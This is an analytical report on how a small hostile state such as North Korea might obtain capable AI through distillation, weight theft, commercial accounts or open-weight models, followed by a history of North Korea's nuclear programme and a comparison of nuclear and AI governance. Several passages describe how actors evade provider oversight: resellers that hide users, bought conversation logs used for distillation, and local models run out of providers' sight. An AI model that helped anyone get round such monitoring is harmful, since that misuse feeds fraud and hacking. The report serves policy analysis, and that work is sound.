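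The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the copying helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't put a precise figure on them. He also said advanced chips still matter.

By a rough calculation, a small state could afford distillation. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output, or 32 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 output is $25 per million tokens, so these would cost $800,000. Training GLM-5.3 on them would take about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, counting only the 39 billion parameters it uses for each token. At 40 per cent utilisation, 200 H100s could do that in a little over a day.

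A real project would cost more, because the team would have to repeat failed runs and discard bad answers. The 32 billion tokens are only about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion used in the early training of Switzerland's Apertus. Distillation refines a model that already exists, so a state with few chips would have to start from someone else's open-weight model.

The results of distillation also depend on which outputs the stronger model provides. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at cyber exploits. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber work, so they would give a copier few good examples to train on. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills.

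AI companies can block suspicious accounts, but they can't easily stop someone who wants to copy a model from buying answers that legitimate customers have already received. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of these customers' conversations. A small state could also buy such logs without contacting Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only route that gives a state a leading closed model without the owner's supervision. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They thought level 5 was out of reach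 at the time and would probably require government help.

"Securing AI Model Weights", a RAND report, defines a Level 4 attack as a routine operation by a leading state hacking group, with roughly 100 skilled people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. North Korea could easily pay for that. The FBI blames its hackers for the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, so an AI laboratory would be unwise to assume they couldn't reach its servers.

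RAND's study is more than two years old, and companies have improved their defences since. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

As far as is publicly known, no state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, although a victim might not notice or might keep quiet. In the best-known leak, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, within about a week of Meta giving them to approved researchers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing Google's trade secrets about AI chips and data-centre software to benefit China. He took designs and software, not a finished model, but the case shows how much an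 insider can remove from a well-defended company. North Korea's IT workers also apply for jobs at AI companies, and any who were hired would have an insider's access.

A stolen model also loses value quickly. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears four to seven months later, the state that stole has gained only those months over one that waited. The advantage would last longer for skills that open models are slow to match. But the state couldn't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone, so it would have to steal again when the developer released one.

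### Opening an account

With a commercial account, a state can use a strong model without having any chips of its own. The Chinese group that used Claude Code for spying in 2025 worked this way. But the provider can see the requests, refuse them, close the account and publish what it found. Providers also withhold some abilities from ordinary customers.

The leading American companies don't serve North Korea, but a customer can hide its location. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies get around similar limits through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and some services that pass requests on to several models conceal information about the user automatically. A North Korean could use the same resellers. The developer's customer checks will miss such users unless the resellers check their customers too.

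Providers have closed many North Korean accounts. *The Offline Turn*, a newsletter report on North Korean hacking by cyberwarrior76, says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed accounts that North Korean hackers had used to debug attack tools and research cryptocurrency. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to the country's IT workers. But the report says the companies close accounts more slowly than the users open new ones.

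### What North Korea has done with AI

North Korea's clearest use of AI is to get its IT workers hired abroad under false identities. 38 North reports that the workers write job applications with language models. In interviews, they copy the live subtitles into a model and read out its answers. They long relied on cruder tricks to get past identity checks, but from the third quarter of 2025 investigators saw more of them using faked images and altered voices.

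AI also helps North Korean workers do their jobs once they are hired. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that workers who could not write basic code or professional English without Claude were passing interviews and holding jobs at Fortune 500 companies. The North Korean government, which takes much of their pay, can therefore send out people who would previously have failed the interview.

AI helps less skilled hackers in a similar way. cyberwarrior76 cites the security company Expel, which studied a group of North Korean operators who could not write code without AI. With it, they ran a campaign that stole about $12 million in three months, a small part of the roughly $2 billion North Korea stole in 2025. 38 North describes the country's more advanced hacking groups using AI to write malicious code, polish phishing emails and fix errors in their programs.

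One group, Kimsuky, may have begun to move away from commercial services. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had installed and run three programs for running language models locally on a server it used to control attacks. Genians also found a searchable index of documents and recovered a request for an AI system to search a collection of documents for passwords and access to cryptocurrency wallets. An American company can't ban a user or read the requests when the model runs on the hackers' own machine.

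The finding comes from Genians alone, and the news agencies that reported it cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. Genians described Kimsuky as still researching and learning. Genians looked for training data and modified models but found neither, and cyberwarrior76 concludes that no North Korean group has yet been seen training or adapting a model of its own. The reported set-up is consistent with a state preferring to use others' AI rather than build its own.

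Research Center 227, a unit under North Korean military intelligence, might change this. It reportedly recruited about 90 specialists in 2025 to work on AI-assisted phishing and automated ways to exploit software flaws. No public evidence yet connects its work to a particular attack.

The available assessments agree that AI has made North Korean operations faster and more numerous but has not given them an entirely new ability. Google's analysts wrote in February 2026 that they had not seen state hackers achieve a breakthrough with AI. Microsoft says AI removes technical obstacles, while people still choose the objectives, targets and timing. North Korea's hackers were stealing large sums long before they had language models.

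### How much harm an older model can do

An attacker needs only a model good enough to beat the target's defences, even if better models exist. AISI found that by June 2026, GLM-5.2 could get about as far through a simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after exposing the Chinese spying campaign that used its earlier models. A group that wanted to try something similar in the summer of 2026 could therefore download a model that appears at least as capable at hacking as those used in the campaign, and run it where no provider could stop it.

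UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Retries can be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro is much weaker, and its low price helps an attacker only if it can sometimes succeed.

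The simulation had no defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, failed attempts could lead the security team to shut the attacker out. The result therefore applies mainly to small, poorly protected networks that an attacker has already entered. There are many small, poorly protected networks, including some run by hospitals and local governments.

A model behind the frontier can also benefit from the defenders' own work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for some security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to develop attacks on the versions people were still running. It produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim only had to click once. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fixes revealed where the flaws were.

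Hackers have begun using downloadable AI software in real attacks. Axios reports that in August 2026 the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

All this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns that its figures don't measure how open models compare in other fields. A state with its own weapons laboratories might also gain less from a chatbot's advice on biology or chemistry than an amateur would, because it already employs experts.

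### What the lag is good for

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. Like Pilz and colleagues, she sees the delay before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", as a chance to prepare. AISI makes the same argument about cyber defence and says the current window is short.

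Whether four to seven months is enough depends on what needs protecting. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and update most users within weeks. A hospital may have equipment it can't update without interrupting treatment, and some industrial machines run for decades on their original software. Vaccines and protective equipment against a new biological threat could also take much longer than seven months to develop and distribute.

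AISI measures the time between two public releases, but a developer knows what its model can do before releasing it. If the developer gives software companies early access, they gain extra weeks or months, though they also need the staff to act on what the model finds.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of controls on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that non-proliferation is infeasible because knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also worry that attempting it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if the controls failed once. They prefer resilience, which means making attacks less damaging whichever model the attacker uses. Against AI-written phishing, for instance, they would rely more on email filters and browser protections than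 on models refusing to write the emails.

The short lag supports their view that governments can't keep abilities scarce for long, but the lag depends on a few companies choosing to publish their weights. Even in the optimistic 1,000-chip example, a state without open weights was about 1.5 to 2.4 years behind Grok 4, plus half a year for training. Publication therefore saves a small state more than a year and nearly all the cost. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their next models closed, the lag would grow for everyone without a large cluster. The models already published would still be available, though, and a company that wanted customers could start publishing again.

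Resilience also takes time and doesn't depend only on money. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over how well it works. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach in 2026. Henry Papadatos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. They can both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack, while most hospitals would need someone to do it for them.

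In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang express more confidence in keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. They propose tracking advanced chips, preventing smuggling and protecting model weights from theft. They are especially concerned about terrorists, who have fewer resources than any state.

Chip controls can limit how many copies of GLM-5.3 a state runs and whether it trains anything large, but they can't stop it from running one copy, since governments can hardly account for every eight-chip server. Protecting closed weights stops a thief from eliminating the four-to-seven-month delay before an open model has the same ability, but it can't stop the ability from spreading after that. Anyone who wants defenders to use that delay, as Toner does, therefore needs some of the security Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. The two proposals conflict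 more over open-weight models, where denying access would mean preventing publication and giving up the benefits Delangue describes.

### Rules for borrowed models

North Korea uses AI for fraud and hacking, and other hostile states could do the same. This is not evidence that such a state could take the lead in AI, because a state that downloads, copies or steals a model depends on a stronger developer for both that model and the next one. The rules that would reduce this misuse also differ from the caps and pauses that dominate the debate over leadership.

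Customer checks make it harder to open accounts and to collect answers for distillation. They will work better if cloud companies and resellers run them too, because a buyer refused by one company can go to another. The checks don't cover models run on private servers, so stricter checks may push some hackers towards open-weight models, as may have happened with Kimsuky. Those models are usually some months behind closed models in capability, but nobody can monitor what the hackers ask them.

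Security standards for model weights protect the strongest closed models, most of which American companies own. The United States can impose these standards alone, and developers can keep training while they comply. Employers also need to check the identities of remote staff, because a North Korean worker with a valid login can get into a company's systems without hacking them.

Rules on publishing weights could lengthen the lag more, but they are harder to apply across borders. A government could require tests for dangerous abilities before publication, or a delay long enough for defenders to prepare. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for cyber risk covers certain closed models and apparently leaves out open ones. Extending it to open models would affect American publishers such as Meta and OpenAI, but GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all come from China.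 To delay models like those, Washington would need Beijing's cooperation, or the companies would have to choose to wait longer than Z.ai's two weeks.

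## How did North Korea get nuclear weapons when most states did not?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the material inside a bomb is very hard to make. But a state can make it if it has uranium, decades to work on it and a powerful neighbour's protection, as North Korea did. This history supports both the people who cite North Korea's bomb because they expect a hostile state to evade controls on AI and those who trust such controls because so few states have nuclear weapons.

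### What a bomb requires

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. A state can use either uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. To enrich it that far, a state turns the uranium into a gas and passes it through thousands of centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The state must then dissolve the radioactive fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb might take 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium.

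Producing these materials also accounted for most of the cost of the first bombs. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the production sites and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons.

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025) has released declassified reports on the experiment. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give them hints.

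The team chose a plutonium weapon over the simpler uranium type used on Hiroshima, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. It was too big for a missile but would fit in an aircraft or a truck. According to Dobson, the Livermore weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

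Nobody built the weapon, so experts judged the design without a test. The three men were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use Livermore's computers and its unclassified library. Frank thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. North Korea's experience supports his view, since its first test in 2006 yielded less than a kiloton, compared with about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima. But its second test, less than three years later, was several times more powerful.

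The experiment's reports also estimated the cost of the plutonium. Producing enough for five to ten weapons a year would require a 200 MW reactor and processing plants, costing about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money. Running them would cost another $10 million a year, including 100 tons of uranium and the salaries of several hundred people, whereas three people could design the weapon.

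### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Controls on nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material because it is the bottleneck. Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear states to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many members complain that the five have not kept that promise. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

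IAEA inspections work much like a financial audit. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone touches it between visits. A government can still break a seal and take the material, but the broken seal would alert other countries.

For its first two decades the system focused on sites that states had declared. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s by running a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA developed an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places.

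Exporters have their own rules. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common limits on nuclear sales. China joined only in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress.

The early limits were easy to evade. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in uranium enrichment. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 supplier companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). By then Pakistan had begun buying components from European firms. It could buy many of the parts for an enrichment plant separately, even though nobody would sell it a complete one.

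### From Yongbyon to the bomb

North Korea's nuclear programme began with Soviet help in the late 1950s. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the country started building its own reactor at Yongbyon in 1979, along with plants to process ore and make fuel. The reactor began operating in 1986. It could generate only 5 MW of electricity, but it ran on natural uranium, so North Korea didn't need to enrich the fuel. In a good year it could produce about 6 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) notes that Britain used essentially the same type of reactor in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads.

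North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The Soviet Union had reportedly made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force. The agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late, and during that time North Korea ran its own reactor without inspectors.

The first inspections showed that North Korea's declaration was false. North Korea had shown the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis showed that there had been several operations, so there was undeclared plutonium, but inspectors couldn't tell whether it was grams or kilograms. American satellite images then showed two apparent waste stores, disguised with trees and other camouflage. North Korea refused to let inspectors in. In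 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed UN sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and opened the way to the Agreed Framework, which the two countries signed that October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to supply two modern power reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion, and would provide fuel oil until they were ready. IAEA inspectors could monitor the freeze but, as Fischer explains, would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected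 waste stores.

The freeze lasted eight years, during which North Korea worked on enriching uranium instead. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television that he had secretly supplied nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, as Yourish and D'Souza report in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. The physicist Robert Nelson, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, says Pakistan got ballistic missile technology in exchange. The Pakistani government denied any such trade, according to the Congressional Research Service.

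In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to having an enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries. That December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, claiming that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained. According to the IAEA, neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council have issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea is still bound by the treaty.

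North Korea then reprocessed the fuel that had been in storage during the freeze. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. After talks with its neighbours and the United States, inspectors returned in 2007 to confirm that Yongbyon had shut down. They left for good in April 2009, and North Korea carried out its second test a month later. It tested again in 2013, twice in 2016, and in September 2017, when it claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb. Most outside estimates of the 2017 explosion's yield exceed 100 kilotons.

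*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. In August President Trump put the number at 57, and the next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said 80 to 120. Ahn later said he was citing a private institute, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). These estimates may disagree less than they appear to if the lower ones count finished weapons and the higher ones count the weapons North Korea could make with its fissile material.

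The arsenal could soon grow much faster. In June 2026 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, that the country can now produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. At 25 kg per bomb, that would be enough for 15 bombs a year. The estimate is uncertain because outsiders rely on satellite images and state media photographs.

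### What made it possible

The technical requirements for a basic nuclear weapon did not rise while North Korea was trying to build one. The physics of a plutonium bomb was the same in 2006 as in 1945, and a reactor design from the 1950s still produced suitable plutonium. North Korea didn't have to match the far better weapons the United States had by then, because a few working bombs were enough to make an attack on it much more dangerous.

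North Korea also had time, with more than a quarter of a century between the start of construction on the Yongbyon reactor and the first test. The programme survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, because the government would not give it up to relieve the shortages. That choice would have been much harder for a leader who had to win elections.

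North Korea mined its own uranium and made its own fuel, so no foreign supplier could stop the reactor by refusing a delivery. Foreign technology helped, first from the Soviet Union and later from Pakistan, but it can't explain the outcome by itself. Of the three customers Khan named in his confession, only North Korea built a bomb. Libya gave up its programme, and Iran still has no bomb after more than 20 years of sanctions, sabotage and air strikes. North Korea already had its own plutonium programme before it bought anything from Khan.

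China, North Korea's neighbour and treaty ally, protected it from the harshest pressure. When the Security Council called on North Korea in May 1993 to honour its inspection agreement, China and Pakistan abstained. China voted for sanctions after the nuclear tests, but it continued to supply oil and to account for most of North Korea's trade. Beijing seems to have feared a nuclear-armed North Korea less than a collapsing one, which could send refugees over the border and bring American troops closer to it. Russia reduced the pressure further in 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, as UNN's *Kim Jong Un ordered the expansion of North Korea’s nuclear program* recounts.

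The remaining option was force, which risked very heavy casualties even before North Korea had a bomb. Seoul, a city of nearly ten million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery. When the United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days.

Syria's experience shows how much North Korea's ability to threaten heavy losses mattered. According to American intelligence, North Korea helped Syria build a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon. Israel destroyed the reactor from the air in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria, which couldn't threaten losses on anything like North Korea's scale, did not retaliate.

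### Why so few others have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of 1979, six states had tested nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly had them. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

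Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove his analysis wrong, but it does show that the ability to build a bomb is a poor guide to who will have one. Japan holds more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian power programme, enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kg each, and has not built any. By common scholarly counts, about 30 states have at least explored nuclear weapons since 1945. Many dropped the idea long before fissile material became the obstacle.

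South Korea stopped trying to build nuclear weapons because the United States, its ally, insisted. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 soldiers from the country, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington threatened to withhold money for a civilian reactor and to reconsider the whole security relationship. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year. The alliance is still a major reason South Korea has no bomb. When Ahn gave parliament his estimate of the North's arsenal in 2026, he also ruled out a South Korean bomb and said the country would rely on deterrence with the United States. The threat worked in the 1970s because South Korea depended on American protection, and the United States had no similar protection to withdraw from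 North Korea.

South Africa did build the bomb. Like North Korea, it was under sanctions and had its own uranium, and by 1989 it had six weapons. President F. W. de Klerk then ordered them dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and he revealed the programme in 1993. By the time he gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, which removed the threat the government had used to justify the weapons. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and it may not have wanted to pass the weapons on to a future black-majority government. Outside controls had not prevented the programme, but IAEA inspectors could confirm that it was over by checking its records and nuclear material.

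Libya gave up its programme in response to both threats and offers. Khan's network had sold it centrifuges, parts and a warhead design, which together were close to what the Council on Foreign Relations article calls a "turn-key" system. In October 2003, seven months after the United States invaded Iraq, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government was already negotiating with Britain and the United States to end its isolation, and in December it renounced the programme. Much of the equipment was still in crates, because Libya had the money to buy it but few people who could make it work.

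In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew Gaddafi and killed him. North Korean officials have repeatedly cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. His fall makes the same bargain harder to offer now, because a government that disarms has to believe its former enemies will leave it in power.

Force had mixed results in Iraq. Israel bombed the country's main reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding secret work on enrichment. Only the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. An air strike can destroy a building, but the engineers may survive and their government may become more determined.

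### Did the system fail or succeed?

North Korea is strong evidence that the system can fail. A poor and isolated country joined the treaty, broke it, left it and built the bomb. It may now be able to make more than a dozen weapons a year. Other governments had warning, because IAEA inspectors exposed the country's false declaration in 1992, 14 years before its first test. Enforcement failed. In 1997, Fischer already considered the Security Council's reluctance to act perhaps more serious than the problems with inspections.

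One argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has worked is that more than 180 countries have joined it as states without nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has gone on to build them. India and Pakistan also built bombs after the treaty took effect, but they had never joined it.

Even in North Korea, controls caused a long delay. When the 1994 freeze began, the country was building a 50 MW reactor that it planned to finish in 1995. Fischer writes that the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Over the eight years of the freeze, that would have been enough for 40 to 80 warheads, about the size of the arsenal that SIPRI estimates for 2026. North Korea might not have finished the reactor on time or run it at full power, but it never completed the reactor after the freeze. The agreement, which its critics call a failure, probably kept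 the arsenal small for more than a decade.

The NPT's effect on the wider record is harder to judge. A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing, so the small number of members with bombs may partly reflect who chose to join. India, Pakistan and Israel, three of the states most interested in a bomb, stayed out, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea signed and pursued weapons anyway. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct statistically for which states chose to join, and still found that ratifying the treaty made a state less likely to seek the bomb. Their result depends on how well the correction captures what governments privately wanted.

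Alliances are the main rival explanation. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had the industry to build nuclear weapons and dangerous neighbours to justify them, but the United States promised to defend all three and could threaten to withdraw that protection. Other governments concluded that a bomb would cost too much, provoke their neighbours or damage their standing. Sweden, for example, had a serious programme in the 1950s and abandoned it in the 1960s, before the NPT existed.

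These explanations overlap, since the United States used the NPT as part of its pressure on South Korea, and allies found it easier to renounce weapons when their neighbours did the same. The treaty probably did less than alliances to persuade the most capable states, but its inspections made cheating easier to detect. Because fissile material is difficult to make, other governments then had years to respond. They stopped South Korea and Libya, where they had something to offer or withhold at a tolerable risk. They also had time to stop North Korea, but China limited the economic pressure and no government was willing to risk an attack on Seoul.

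## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

Lessons from the nuclear record apply to AI only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that decided the nuclear outcome. It does in some of these ways, but in others it differs enough to reverse the lesson.

### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problems: how societies first try to control a powerful new technology, how rival states manage the danger of conflict over it, what international bodies and treaties could do, and how a government should regulate safety at home.

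Many critics reject the comparison because the technologies are so different. Afina and Lewis (2023) say in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the model "would not work at all well". Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, and identifies three such uses.

Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy to think about AI. Under mutual assured destruction, neither Cold War superpower dared to attack because the other would destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state doesn't seek dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the project. Researchers also take warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve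 the American lead. Researchers can also cite the plan when they propose something equally ambitious for AI, because governments once took it seriously.

Hatz included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so we should expect them to report some. Her argument also doesn't support forecasts about North Korea. Concepts and warnings can apply to very different technologies, but a forecast based on nuclear history is reliable only if similar causes are at work in AI. If the number of nuclear states stayed low because fissile material is hard to make, AI will follow the same course only if chips are a similar obstacle.

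### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Mining and milling produce yellowcake, a concentrated uranium powder, and enrichment turns it into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories produce chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may or may not have dangerous abilities. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, which gives outsiders a chance to monitor them.

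Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. The data centre is then the equivalent of the enrichment plant, but it is harder to inspect. Diverted uranium leaves a shortfall in a plant's accounts, whereas a chip is still in its rack after a forbidden training run and looks the same as before. An inspector would need to know what the chip had computed, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no obvious nuclear precedent for checking that.

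A data centre can also switch to a new task quickly. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is the shortest time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. Once Stargate UAE has its full gigawatt, with the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than 12 days.

The nuclear comparison holds for scarcity, since a state can't train a frontier model without enough chips, just as it can't build a bomb without fissile material. It is weaker for monitoring, because inspectors who count a state's chips learn only what it could do with them.

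### Fewer suppliers than the nuclear trade

Supply is more concentrated for AI than for nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but it has no domestic substitute for Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

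Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that AI development is spread across many firms and countries. They note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. But most notable models are far from the frontier. Belfield is concerned only with the largest training runs, and he expects that just five to ten of the biggest companies will be able to carry them out. Epoch AI's figures support him, since five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

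Belfield acknowledges that his argument assumes larger training runs will keep producing better models, and that it would weaken if new methods greatly reduced the compute required or let developers train across many scattered sites. New methods already reduce the compute needed to match an older model, so his argument is stronger for a state trying to build frontier models than for one trying to catch up with last year's.

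A monopoly on supplies can also end sooner than its owners expect. The United States and Britain began buying up the world's uranium ore in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. The Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and tested a bomb in 1949. Sastry and colleagues note that American export controls now give other countries a similar reason to build a chip supply chain without American parts. That matters mainly for China, since no small state has Huawei's resources.

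### Finding a hidden site

A frontier cluster is much harder to hide than an enrichment plant because it uses far more power. North Korea's estimated output of 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year takes roughly 75,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per unit. Even if North Korea's centrifuges use four times as much, they draw only about 1.7 MW on average. The cluster in the Grok 4 example would need about 270 MW, more than 150 times as much.

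Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. To hide one, a state could build it deep underground, but they estimate that a large data centre there takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so its chips could be out of date by the time it opened.

A small cluster, however, would leave fewer traces than a centrifuge plant. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 1.7 MW with cooling, roughly the same as the centrifuges, but enrichment also scatters tiny particles of uranium that inspectors can collect on a cloth. In 2003 the IAEA found some at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated the building first. Chips leave no such particles, and they emit no radiation, so customs officers can't detect them at a port as they might detect nuclear material.

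Baker still makes a good case that inspectors could verify an AI agreement. He studied agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. Earlier systems failed, most clearly in Iraq.

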